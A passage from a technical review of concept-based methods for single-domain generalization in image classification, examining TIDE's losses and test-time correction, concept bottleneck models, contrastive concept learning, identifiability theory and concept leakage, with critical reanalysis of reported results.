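O_c^k(x) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min\big(S_x^c(i,j),\, G_x^k(i,j)\big)}{\sum_{i,j} G_x^k(i,j)} .
$$

If a snout covers four locations with saliencies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, its overlap is 2.0/4, or 0.5. Dividing by the part's area prevents large parts from scoring higher merely because of their size. A part stays on the list for a class if its average overlap over the class's training images exceeds a threshold.

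This filter removes parts that the network can't detect, but it may also remove useful ones. The ordinary classifier is only about 34% accurate on the other PACS domains after training on photos. If it recognizes photographed dogs by their ears and ignores their snouts, the filter discards the snout, even though the snout might be easier to recognize in a sketch.

### The training losses

TIDE adds three terms to the cross-entropy loss for the class, $\mathcal{L}_c$. The simplest is a second cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}_k$, for predicting the concepts. Another, the concept saliency alignment loss, penalizes the network if the saliency map for a concept differs from the concept map:

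$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSA}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j} \big(S_x^k(i,j) - G_x^k(i,j)\big)^2 ,
$$

where $k$ runs over the $m$ parts that passed the filter for class $c$. This term controls which region affects the concept prediction, but it doesn't require a snout to have similar features in different styles.

The local concept contrastive loss is meant to do that. It first adds up the network's features over the region of one part:

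$$
f_x^k(l) = \sum_{i,j} G_x^k(i,j)\, F_x(i,j,l) .
$$

The vector $f_x^k$ has one entry per channel and describes only that part of the image. The loss compares three such vectors:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCC}} = \max(0,\; \alpha + d_+ - d_-), \qquad d_+ = \|f_x^k - f_{x^+}^k\|, \quad d_- = \|f_x^k - f_{x^-}^{k'}\| .
$$

Here $d_+$ and $d_-$ are the anchor's distances from the positive and the negative, $x^+$ is an altered copy of the anchor image $x$, and $x^-$ is an image that shows a different part, $k'$. This triplet loss reaches zero once $d_-$ exceeds $d_+$ by at least the margin α, which Agarwal and colleagues set to 1.

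For example, suppose a photographed snout has the vector (3, 1), its altered copy (1, 2), and an ear from another image (1, 3). The snout is 2.24 from its copy and 2.83 from the ear, so the loss is 2.24 − 2.83 + 1 = 0.41. If training moves the copy to (2, 1), the first distance falls to 1 and the loss to zero. Giving every region the same vector would produce a loss of 1, so collapse doesn't minimise the loss.

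Agarwal and colleagues describe the loss as bringing eyes from different domains together, but they have only one source domain. They imitate the others by blurring images, reducing the number of colour levels (quantization), or replacing the images with outlines from the Canny edge detector. The positive pair is therefore one region of one photo before and after the alteration, never the snouts of two different dogs. The concept name determines the region and ensures that the negative shows something else, but it doesn't connect different examples of the same part.

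Another weakness of the formula for $f_x^k$ is that it sums features instead of averaging them. Suppose two regions both have features of (1, 1) at every location, but one covers two locations and the other twenty. Their vectors are (2, 2) and (20, 20), which are 25.5 apart. As a negative pair, they would exceed the margin because of the difference in region size alone, and the network would not need to learn any difference between the parts. The positive pair doesn't have this problem, since the alterations leave the part where it was.

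### Checking a prediction against its parts

After training, Agarwal and colleagues average the vectors of each part over all the training images that contain it. The result is the part's concept signature:

$$
p^k = \frac{f_{x_1}^k + f_{x_2}^k + \dots + f_{x_n}^k}{n} ,
$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are those images. A test image comes without concept maps, so TIDE uses the saliency maps from its own concept predictions instead. It compares the resulting vectors with the signatures by cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the region.

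In one of their examples, the network classifies a person as a guitar. A guitar should have strings and knobs, but the saliency maps for these parts fall on the person's legs or the background, and the vectors don't match the signatures. A cosine similarity below 0.9 triggers a correction:

1. Hide the region that contributed most to the current prediction.
2. Classify the remaining image.
3. Compare the parts of the newly predicted class with their signatures.
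4. Accept the new class if they match. Otherwise, hide its most salient region as well and repeat, up to ten times.

The printed algorithm multiplies the image by the salient region's mask, which would keep that region and hide everything else. The text describes the opposite, so the formula presumably leaves out a "one minus". The printed algorithm also starts a correction if any part fails to match, but accepts a new class as soon as one part matches. It could therefore start an unnecessary correction when a dog's ears are hidden, or accept a wrong class because a single part looks plausible.

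The check can only establish that an image contains something similar to the expected parts, and the paper's supplement shows errors that it misses. In a sketch of an elephant, the lines on the trunk matched guitar strings and the dot-like eyes matched knobs. TIDE also classified a cartoon house as a person because some of its details looked like eyes and lips.

The correction also makes classification slower. Grad-CAM needs a backward pass through part of the network for every map, so checking a class with three parts takes at least three such passes, and each further round adds more.

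### What each component adds

Agarwal and colleagues added the components one at a time on PACS, using a ResNet-18. Each column shows the average accuracy on the other three domains after training on the domain named in that column.

| Training | Photo | Sketch | Art | Cartoon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss | 33.65 | 34.15 | 65.38 | 64.20 | 49.35 |
| + concept labels | 33.81 | 35.44 | 65.47 | 64.12 | 49.71 |
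| + saliency alignment | 34.27 | 35.14 | 66.11 | 64.23 | 49.93 |
| + contrastive loss | 65.37 | 66.12 | 80.28 | 82.91 | 73.67 |
| + test-time correction | 74.36 | 73.11 | 86.24 | 86.37 | 80.02 |

Concept labels alone added only 0.36 points. One likely reason is that GPT-3.5 produces one list of parts per class, so the labels "snout", "ears" and "tail" provide little information beyond the label "dog". Saliency alignment, which also uses the locations of the parts, added another 0.22 points. The contrastive loss then added 23.74 points, and the correction added 6.35.

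Agarwal and colleagues keep the concept labels and the saliency alignment because the correction needs reliable maps for each part. Their experiment doesn't show whether the contrastive loss would work as well without these two terms, since they always added it last.

The best earlier method in their comparison is PromptD, from *Prompt-Driven Dynamic Object-Centric Learning for Single Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It uses learned prompts that describe the scene to select features related to the object. Agarwal and colleagues give its average as 71.87%, so TIDE leads by only 1.80 points before correction. However, PromptD's four results average 71.12%, the figure that also appears in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026), which would make the lead 2.55 points. Either way, most of TIDE's advantage on PACS comes from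 the correction, which could in principle be combined with other training methods.

Agarwal and colleagues report results on the other benchmarks only with the correction. NJPP uses a text-to-image generator for augmentation, and DSU-MAD models uncertainty in the features.

| Benchmark | Best earlier method in the comparison | TIDE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 71.87 (PromptD) | 80.02 | 8.15 |
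| VLCS | 63.71 (DSU-MAD) | 77.08 | 13.37 |
| Office-Home | 57.85 (NJPP) | 74.01 | 16.16 |
| DomainNet, 40 classes | 73.30 (NJPP) | 82.14 | 8.84 |

Two other printed averages, TIDE's on VLCS and NJPP's on Office-Home, don't quite match the results they average, but correcting all three leaves the average gain at about 12 points. Agarwal and colleagues don't report how much TIDE's accuracy varies between training runs.

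TIDE reportedly reaches 74.01% on Office-Home with one training domain and a ResNet-18, which is surprisingly high. *PAPT++* (2026) lists more than twenty methods that train on three Office-Home domains with the larger ResNet-50, and the best of them reaches 72.36%. The averages aren't directly comparable, because the single-source tests combine source and target domains differently, but less training data and a smaller network should be a disadvantage. The comparison tables in *PAPT++* don't include TIDE, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

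### How much the correction fixes

Agarwal and colleagues analyse the correction for a network that trains on photos and classifies sketches. Accuracy rises from 74.79% to 82.29%. TIDE leaves 72.2% of the sketches alone, and 93.8% of those predictions are correct. It tries to correct the other 27.8% and ends with the right class for 52.5% of them. The figures are consistent:

$$
0.722 \times 0.938 + 0.278 \times 0.525 = 0.677 + 0.146 = 0.823 .
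$$

They also allow a rough estimate of how well TIDE detects its own errors. The sketches it did not flag contributed 67.7 points of the initial 74.79% accuracy, so the flagged ones contributed about 7.1. About 25% of the flagged predictions were correct at first, compared with 52.5% after correction.

| Sketches | Share | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 72.2% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
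| Flagged for correction | 27.8% | about 25% | 52.5% |
| All | 100% | 74.8% | 82.3% |

By the same calculation, the check flagged about 82% of all errors. The check would be useful even without the correction, since a person could review the flagged images.

But an ordinary classifier's confidence also gives some warning of errors, and Agarwal and colleagues don't test whether the signatures work better. One test would be to flag the least confident 27.8% of predictions and count the errors among them. They also don't test whether hiding a region and reclassifying the image would help without the signatures. Without these comparisons, the 7.5-point gain is evidence for the whole procedure, but not for the concepts in particular.

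### Guiding a network with masks

TIDE's saliency alignment is a form of explanation-guided learning, an older approach that trains a network to base its predictions on chosen regions. This approach has also improved accuracy on new domains only slightly in other studies.

Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, used hand-drawn masks of whole objects. Every fifth pass through the training data, they computed a saliency map for the correct class of each image. If the map's peak lay outside the object, they set the network's activations outside the object to zero. If the peak lay inside, they kept the activations wherever the saliency was above zero. They trained a ResNet-50 on about 25,000 photographs from the MSCOCO dataset and tested it on six unseen domains, including clipart, paintings and sketches.

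Average accuracy on the unseen domains rose by about 1.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 2.56%. Accuracy on new MSCOCO photographs hardly changed, at 62.04% with the masks and 61.87% without. Zunino and colleagues warn against applying the masks at every step, because the network would then ignore context completely and do worse on both old and new domains.

The masks changed which regions the network relied on. The guided network located the object better on 1,321 images, according to an automatic measure. When crowd workers compared the two networks' saliency maps for these images, a majority preferred the guided network's map for 887 of them. But relying more on the object didn't improve accuracy much.

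Human masks are expensive, so Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, train a second network to produce them. Their method, ALIGN, alternates between updating this masker and updating the classifier. If $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class and $M(x)$ is the mask, the masker minimizes

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \big(f_y(x \odot M(x)) - f_y(x \odot (1 - M(x))) - 1\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \|M(x)\|_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} ,
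$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the classifier is confident about the visible region and not about the hidden one. The second keeps the mask small, and the third discourages ragged edges. The classifier then learns to make its saliency map match the mask.

Hong and colleagues trained ALIGN on one VLCS domain and tested it on another, covering all twelve ordered pairs. It beat three other explanation-guided methods and ERM in eight of them. In the other four, it did worse than ERM, by up to 7.6 points. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ERM.

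Poor masks can also reduce accuracy. When Hong and colleagues used masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation model, accuracy on new images from the training domain was lower than with no guidance in all four VLCS domains, by 2.65 points on LabelMe. They conclude that such external masks improve performance, but their VLCS accuracy figures contradict this. Using each pixel's brightness as the mask gave 86.90% on VOC2007, almost the same as ALIGN's 86.91%, so a gain from guidance doesn't prove that the masks mark meaningful regions.

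These experiments also suggest that the VLCS baseline in the TIDE paper may be too low. Agarwal and colleagues list ERM at 59.06%, but Hong and colleagues got 64.6% with the same type of network, which is higher than the best earlier method in TIDE's table (63.71%). The two groups may have divided the data differently. TIDE's 77.08% is still far higher, but its advantage over a well-trained ordinary network may be smaller than it appears.

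### Are the concepts responsible for the gain?

Guidance alone added 0.22 points in TIDE and about 1.3 in the other two studies, so it can't account for the 23.74 points gained when the contrastive loss was added. But that step presumably introduced altered images as well as the loss, because Agarwal and colleagues used blurring, quantization and Canny edges to create the triplets, which the earlier rows of the ablation don't seem to include. The supplement has no control that uses the same altered images without concepts.

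They describe the alterations as slight, but an edge detector turns a photo into a line drawing. *SketchParse* (2017) used the Canny detector to make training images for sketch analysis because its outlines looked more like human strokes than those of two alternatives. *SketchyGAN* (2018) notes, however, that people don't draw exactly along an object's edges and that they leave out much of the background and detail. It still found edge maps useful as extra training data for generating images from sketches.

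*Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches* (2022) trains sketch classifiers on edge maps of photographs, without concepts or real sketches. Its experiments suggest that edge detection alone isn't enough. Accuracy was poor with one kind of edge map and a fixed threshold but improved with geometric distortions and a wider variety of edge maps. TIDE's simple outlines might therefore explain only part of its success on sketches.

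TIDE's results on PACS support the edge explanation for networks trained on photos. Before correction, such a network scores 74.79% on sketches and averages 65.37% over all three unseen domains. If both figures describe the same network, it averages only about 60.7% on paintings and cartoons. Paintings usually resemble photos more than sketches do, and in the multi-source experiments SelfReg was almost ten points more accurate on paintings than on sketches. A network whose training included outlines of photos could plausibly be more accurate on sketches than on paintings.

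The resemblance between edge maps and test images explains less of the gain when the training images are sketches. The edge map of a sketch is still a line drawing, yet adding the contrastive loss raised accuracy on photos, paintings and cartoons by 31 points. Blurring and quantization might help here by making the network less sensitive to the exact appearance of pencil strokes. The gains on VLCS are also hard to attribute to this resemblance, because all its domains are photographs. But nobody has reported how much of the VLCS gains comes from the contrastive loss and how much from the correction.

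The diffusion model may also help, because it learned from images in many styles. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* shows how much such a model can add without concepts. Its method, PAPT, trains a classifier on both real and generated images. On PACS, adding images generated from "a photo of a [class]" raised average accuracy from 46.60% to 58.78%. Most of the increase came when the real training images were sketches. In that case accuracy rose from 27.50% to 66.91%, slightly above TIDE's 66.12% without correction. When the real images were photos, accuracy rose only 6.23 points, because the generated images were photos too. Further steps that varied the style brought PAPT's average to 72.72%, about one point below TIDE without correction.

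TIDE makes more limited use of the diffusion model. The classifier never trains on the synthetic images, and the concept maps only mark where the parts are in existing training images. Agarwal and colleagues also use only source-domain maps during training. The saliency alignment loss relies on the same maps and had almost no effect on accuracy, so knowledge from the diffusion model probably explains less of the gain than the altered images do. That knowledge could still matter in the contrastive loss, where the maps determine which features the network compares.

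A direct test would keep the contrastive loss and the three alterations but replace every concept map with a mask that covers the whole image. The negatives would then come from other classes instead of other parts. If accuracy on PACS stayed near 73.67%, the altered images and the loss would be enough for training without locating the parts. A second version could use randomly placed masks of the same size as the parts, to show whether comparing small regions helps even when they have no meaning. Zunino and colleagues ran a similar comparison for their own method by training networks with and without masks, and with and without augmentation. The masks helped in both cases, so the cause of their much smaller gain is clearer than the cause of TIDE's.

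## Training a layer of concepts, and whether it carries over to new domains

TIDE predicts an object's parts alongside its class, but its network doesn't force the class prediction to depend on them. A concept bottleneck model does, because it first scores a list of concepts and then a small classifier predicts the class from those scores alone. If the network still recognizes the concepts in a new domain, the class prediction should stay accurate too. Several groups have trained the concept layer with a contrastive loss, mostly to get clearer concepts rather than to generalize to new domains.

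### From image to concepts to class

Koh and colleagues proposed the design in 2020. A backbone $g$ turns an image $x$ into a concept vector $\hat c = g(x)$ with $k$ entries, and a classifier $h$ turns that vector into a class prediction $\hat y = h(\hat c)$. The usual training loss penalizes errors in both:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{BCE}(\hat c_j, c_j) + \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}(\hat y, y)
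$$

BCE, the binary cross-entropy, treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question, and CE is the ordinary cross-entropy for the class.

Suppose a classifier uses three concepts to distinguish two red birds, a flycatcher and a cardinal. The flycatcher's score is "red body" plus twice "black wings" minus twice "red wings". The cardinal's score is the same, but with the signs of the two wing concepts reversed.

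| Image of a flycatcher | Red body | Black wings | Red wings | Flycatcher score | Cardinal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| Dark photo | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Dark photo, wings corrected by a person | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 | −1.1 |

The model gets the dark photo wrong, but a person can see which concept caused the error and correct its score. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

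The restriction can reduce accuracy. *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) compared bottleneck models with an unrestricted network on the same frozen features. On CelebA, the unrestricted network reached 64.7% accuracy, and a bottleneck with a linear classifier reached 49.8%. A two-layer classifier raised this only to 51.0%, so the chosen concepts probably lacked information that the task needed. When the task was to add handwritten digits, the linear classifier reached 44.2% and the two-layer one 68.6%, slightly above the unrestricted network's 67.6%. The concepts were sufficient for this task, but a linear classifier couldn't combine them.

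The other drawback is that the loss above needs a label for every concept on every image. In CUB, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, that means labelling 312 attributes per image. Contrastive losses can train the layer with few concept labels or none.

### Discovering concepts from class labels

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents BotCL, which uses no concept labels. BotCL learns one vector for each of $k$ concepts and compares each vector with the backbone's features at every location, producing an attention map that shows where the concept appears. It then sums each map and squashes the total into a score $t_\kappa$ between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A single linear layer predicts the class from these scores.

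The contrastive loss compares the scores of two images. Wang and colleagues first rescale them to run from −1 to 1, with $\hat t = 2t - 1$, and then compute

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum \alpha(y,y') \log J, \qquad
J = \begin{cases} \sigma(\hat t \cdot \hat t') & \text{if } y = y' \\ 1 - \sigma(\hat t \cdot \hat t') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}
$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the sum runs over pairs of images in the batch $B$, and $\alpha$ corrects for the larger number of pairs from different classes. Wang and colleagues call this self-supervision, but the pairs come from the class labels.

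If every score is 0 or 1, the dot product is the number of concepts on which two images match minus the number on which they differ. With three concepts, images scored (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) match on two and differ on one, so the dot product is 1. The loss is 0.31 if they belong to the same class and 1.31 if they don't. For images of different classes, the loss falls below 0.69 only if they differ on more than half of the concepts. This is a strange requirement for birds, since most species share most of their parts.

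This requirement also cannot be met for many classes at once, because in 50 dimensions at most 51 vectors can all have negative dot products with one another. BotCL used 50 concepts for its experiments on natural images. This limit may be one reason why it matched ordinary networks with fewer than 200 classes but not with more, although 50 scores also carry limited information for distinguishing so many classes.

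Wang and colleagues compared the contrastive loss with a reconstruction loss, which trains a decoder to redraw the image from its concept scores.

| Model | CUB | ImageNet, 200 classes | MNIST digits | Synthetic shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73.1 | 78.6 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 69.3 | 72.0 | 98.3 | 78.5 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 74.0 | 79.5 | 98.0 | 99.8 |

The contrastive version does better except on digits, whose strokes always appear in roughly the same place and are easy to redraw. Wang and colleagues also varied the weight of the contrastive loss and found that adding the loss almost always raised accuracy, most clearly on CUB and the synthetic shapes. They were surprised that a loss using the same labels as the classifier helped.

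Two further terms encourage a concept's features to be similar across images and distinct from those of other concepts. They hardly affected accuracy on natural images. In a user study on CUB, people found something consistent in a concept's highlighted regions in 87% of responses, compared with 95% for regions the researchers marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles.

The concepts were less clean where Wang and colleagues could check them against known shapes. BotCL's purity, which measures whether a concept covers only one shape, was 0.74 with 15 concepts. Plain K-means clustering reached 0.98, but a classifier built on its clusters was only 74.7% accurate. A bottleneck can evidently classify almost perfectly even when its concepts mix several things.

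### A contrastive loss across domains

Wang and colleagues didn't test BotCL on a new domain. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, did so when they compared it with a method of their own. Their network builds on SENN, an earlier design that learns concepts without labels. One part, $F$, extracts the concept vector, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. Another part, $H$, computes how relevant each concept is to the image at hand. The prediction is

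$$
\hat y = \omega_1 A\big(F(x) \odot H(x)\big) + \omega_2 T\big(F(x)\big),
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $A$ is a shallow network that combines the results. $T$, the saliency network, predicts the class from the concepts without the relevance scores, which is meant to favour concepts that are useful on their own.

The contrastive term, CCL, is SimCLR's loss on altered copies of images, with the concept vector $F(x)$ in place of the representation and a temperature of 0.5. A second term, called prototype grounding, pulls each image's concept vector towards a prototype for its class. The prototype $C_y$ for class $y$ mixes the average concept vectors of a sample $S_y^s$ from the source domain and a sample $S_y^t$ from the target domain:

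$$
C_y \leftarrow \frac{\mu}{|S_y^s|}\sum_{x \in S_y^s} F(x) + \frac{1-\mu}{|S_y^t|}\sum_{x \in S_y^t} F(x)
$$

A higher $\mu$ ties the concepts more closely to the source. The full objective adds up the prediction and reconstruction losses, the contrastive loss, the grounding loss and a term that makes concept vectors of the same class similar. (The printed formula for the last term rewards dissimilarity, so it presumably lacks a minus sign.)

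The prototypes need labelled images from the target domain. Sinha and colleagues call the task "domain generalization" in their tables, but they train on a limited number of target images, so it is domain adaptation, which is considerably easier. The table shows their results averaged over the pairs of source and target domains in each dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | BotCL | Saliency network only | + grounding | + contrastive loss |
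|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home (12 pairs) | 66.2 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 65.6 | 67.3 |
| DomainNet (7 pairs) | 60.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| VisDA (2 pairs) | 64.6 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| Digits (6 pairs) | 52.3 | 31.7 | 48.7 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

The contrastive term adds between 0.8 and 2.5 points. On Office-Home it helps for all twelve pairs, and the three largest gains, 3.5 to 4.1 points, are on pairs with clipart or art as the target. The saliency network makes almost no difference, since its results on DomainNet, VisDA and the digits are the same as SENN's. Sinha and colleagues never tested the contrastive loss without grounding, because they considered grounding essential for consistent concepts, so the effect of the contrastive loss alone is unknown.

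BotCL does worse than the ordinary network on three of the four datasets. Its worst result is on the digits, where it reaches 17% accuracy when trained mainly on USPS and tested on MNIST. The ordinary network reaches 74%, and guessing would give about 10%. Sinha and colleagues ran BotCL themselves, so a failure this severe could come from unsuitable settings or from the method.

Some of the baselines also look unreliable. On Office-Home, an unsupervised bottleneck model has the same accuracy as the ordinary network, to one decimal place, on all twelve pairs, and the version with only the saliency network matches the ordinary network on eleven. Separately trained networks would rarely agree so closely. The two rightmost columns contain no such duplicates, so the estimate for the contrastive term is more credible than the comparison with the ordinary network.

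Sinha and colleagues also measured fidelity, the overlap between the sets of concepts that two images of the same class activate. On the object datasets, fidelity was 0.21 to 0.31 with SENN and 0.47 to 0.70 with grounding. Adding the contrastive loss changed no reported fidelity score by more than 0.02, so although the loss improved accuracy, it did not make the concepts more consistent within a class.

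### Repairing CLIP's concept scores

CLIP can score any named concept without concept labels by comparing an image with a phrase, but its scores can be inaccurate. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, checked these scores against expert labels. On CUB, a classifier using the scores identified 75.8% of the birds correctly, but concept accuracy was only 24.4%. CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to all its parts, so an orange bird with black wings could score highly for orange wings.

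Their method, CSS, adds a trainable linear layer that corrects the scores. For a pair of images $i$ and $j$ of the same class, with concept scores $C_i$ and $C_j$, the contrastive loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(C_i, C_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{m \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(C_i, C_m)/\tau)},
$$

where the other images in the sum come from different classes. Two more terms train the classifier and, on the few images that have concept labels, pull the scores towards those labels. Selvaraj and colleagues use the contrastive loss to spread the effect of these few labels to unlabelled images of the same class.

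With 30% of CUB's concept labels, concept accuracy rose to 63.5% and class accuracy to 81.5%. On AwA2, a dataset of animals, 1.4% of the labels raised concept accuracy from 49.0% to 81.1%. When Selvaraj and colleagues fine-tuned LaBo with the same labels, its class accuracy was similar but its concept accuracy was lower, especially with few labels. They credit both the added layer and the contrastive loss, but they report no version without the contrastive loss, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it.

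Better concept scores don't help if the list has too few concepts to tell similar species apart. CSS misclassified 27 of the 30 test photographs of California gulls, 13 of them as western gulls, and even the expert labels for the two species were nearly the same. Adding 128 concepts for four easily confused species and retraining the classifier reduced the errors from 27 to 14.

CoAt-CBM, from Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, contrasts the concepts within one image instead of comparing images. For each concept, a learned query collects the relevant parts of CLIP's image features into a vector, and the score $s_i$ is its cosine similarity with the concept's text embedding. A language model has listed concepts for each class. If $P$ contains the concepts listed for the image's class and $N$ all the others, the loss is

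$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in P} \exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{i \in P} \exp(s_i/\tau) + \sum_{i \in N} \exp(s_i/\tau)} .
$$

Because the sum over $P$ is inside the logarithm, one listed concept with a high score is enough to make the loss small. If two listed concepts score 0.8 and 0.2, an unlisted one scores 0.5, and the temperature is 0.1, the loss is 0.05, and the gradient pushes the higher listed score up about 400 times as hard as the lower one. This helps if the weaker concept is hidden in the image, since the loss can be small without it. But the network could also keep the loss small by relying on a single reliable concept per class and ignoring the rest.

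Zhong and colleagues tested the model without this loss and with binary cross-entropy in its place. To measure relevance, they asked GPT-4o whether each of the highest-scoring concepts for each test image was relevant to the image. The figures below are averages over six datasets.

| Concept loss | Class accuracy | Relevant concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 34.8 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 88.9 | 68.3 |
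| Contrastive | 90.2 | 76.2 |

The contrastive loss more than doubles the share of relevant concepts and adds 0.3 points of accuracy. But the relevance score doesn't show whether the network detects the concepts themselves. Training marks a concept as positive whenever it is on the list for the class, whether or not the photograph shows it. A network could therefore recognize a dog first and then raise every score on the dog list, and it would still do well on the test because most of those concepts would be relevant to most pictures of dogs.

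### What data would be enough to recover the concepts

These methods don't guarantee that the learned scores correspond to real concepts. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that learned scores must do so under certain conditions. They assume that each observation $x$ comes from hidden variables $z$ through an unknown function, $x = f(z)$. This function can be highly nonlinear, but it must be differentiable and never map two different $z$ to the same $x$. A simple concept is a direction $a$ in the hidden space, and its value for an observation is the dot product $\langle a, z\rangle$. For the concept "red", this value might be the intensity of the colour.

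The learner gets one general dataset and several filtered ones. A filtered dataset favours observations in which one or more concepts are close to a chosen value, such as pictures of dark red objects. If $p$ is the general distribution and the filter for a single concept keeps values near $b$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the filtered distribution is

$$
p_C(z) \propto p(z)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(b - \langle a, z\rangle)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).
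$$

Rajendran and colleagues show that $n$ concepts typically require $n + 2$ datasets, including the general one. Five concepts would need seven datasets even if the hidden space had 1,000 dimensions. Most earlier theory would require about 1,000 datasets in that case, because it is meant to recover all the hidden variables. The concepts must be linearly independent, and the filters must vary enough. In particular, for any two concepts, some dataset must be filtered by the first but not the second. If every dataset filtered for beaks is also filtered for feathers, no method can use these data to distinguish the two concepts.

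When the conditions hold, any model that fits all the datasets exactly gives the true concept values, except that the concepts may be in a different order and each may have a different scale and starting point. Its values for "red" might run from 3 to 7 instead of 0 to 1, but they can't mix red with size.

Contrastive learning provides a practical way to fit such a model. For each filtered dataset, a network learns to tell its examples from general ones. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions shows what the network has to compute:

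$$
\ln \frac{p_C(z)}{p(z)} = -\frac{\langle a, z\rangle^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{b\,\langle a, z\rangle}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}
$$

The right-hand side depends on the observation only through the concept's value. Rajendran and colleagues therefore give the network a final layer with this quadratic form, so that the earlier layers learn $\langle a, z\rangle$.

They tested the method on artificial data with two to four concepts and three to eight hidden dimensions. The recovered concept values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true values. The average correlation between matched pairs of recovered and true concepts was 0.96 to 0.98 for two concepts but 0.86 to 0.92 for three or four. This suggests the network found the right set of directions but still mixed some concepts slightly.

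The theorem doesn't extend to an unseen domain, because filtering changes how often each kind of observation occurs but can't add kinds that the general dataset lacks. If that dataset contains only photographs, the theorem doesn't cover sketches. The theorem also requires examples selected by concept, whereas BotCL and Sinha and colleagues use class labels and altered copies.

### Class information in the concept scores

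A concept layer can pass the classifier information beyond the concepts it is labelled with. Researchers call this leakage. In the bird example, suppose the network scores "red body" at 0.9 for every flycatcher and 0.7 for every cardinal. Both scores correctly indicate a red bird, but the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart. If a person corrects both scores to 1, the difference disappears and accuracy falls. A drop in accuracy after correct interventions is therefore a practical sign of leakage.

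Concept scores can contain almost all the information about an image's class even when the concepts' names have little to do with the picture. In an extreme case from Zhong and colleagues' ablation, their model without the contrastive loss was 98.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, but GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of its top concepts relevant. BotCL shows a milder form of this. Wang and colleagues found that its scores also encode details such as the area a concept covers, and that accuracy falls when a penalty forces the scores close to 0 or 1.

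In Sinha and colleagues' design, the relevance network $H$ works directly on the image and has about the same capacity as the concept network, so it could supply class information whatever the concepts are. They also set the number of concepts equal to the number of classes and pull each class towards one prototype, which would allow every concept to become a class detector. Their examples suggest that not every concept did. One Office-Home concept responded to round faces, including those of alarm clocks and rotary telephones, and a VisDA concept responded to both aeroplanes and some oddly shaped cars.

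Contrastive losses that choose pairs by class may encourage leakage, because any score that identifies the class will lower the loss. Concept labels that are the same for every image of a class, like TIDE's, have a similar weakness.

Leakage matters under distribution shift because a "red wings" score that actually measures resemblance to the cardinals in the training photos will fail wherever an ordinary class prediction would. A direct test is to change one attribute and keep the rest of the image the same, for example by giving a cardinal black wings. A network that detects wing color would then raise its "black wings" score and lower its "red wings" score, while one that infers the concepts from the species would still give "red wings" a high score. Accuracy on ordinary test images can't distinguish the two networks, since almost all cardinals in those images have red wings.

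### Concepts that belong to one domain

A classifier can predict the wrong class even when its concept scores are accurate. For example, a classifier trained on photographs might learn that "black and white" is evidence for a zebra. It could then label a pencil sketch of a horse as a zebra, because the concept detector correctly identifies the sketch as black and white. Errors like this would make the classifier predict a few classes too often in the new domain.

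*Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents LanCE, a method that reduces the influence of such domain-specific concepts. Text can approximate a visual shift in a vision-language model, so LanCE uses a language model's descriptions of many possible domains and needs no images from them. A penalty called domain descriptor orthogonality makes predictions less dependent on the domain characteristics they describe.

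The simplest example is a linear classifier on CLIP's concept scores. Let $d$ be the text embedding of "a sketch of a horse" minus that of "a photo of a horse". If replacing a real photo of a horse with a real sketch changes the image embedding by about $d$, the concept scores change by about $Td$, where the rows of $T$ are the concepts' text embeddings. The class scores then change by about $WTd$, where $W$ contains the classifier's weights. Keeping $WTd$ close to zero would make the prediction nearly the same for the photo and the sketch.

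Zeng and colleagues report that the penalty works with several existing concept-based models and significantly improves their accuracy on unseen domains across four standard benchmarks and three new ones. The penalty constrains the final prediction rather than acting as a contrastive loss. It can't restore a concept that the new domain lacks, such as fur in a line drawing. It may also weaken a useful cue, such as black and white stripes, which are good evidence for a zebra in a photograph.

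### Correcting concepts after a shift

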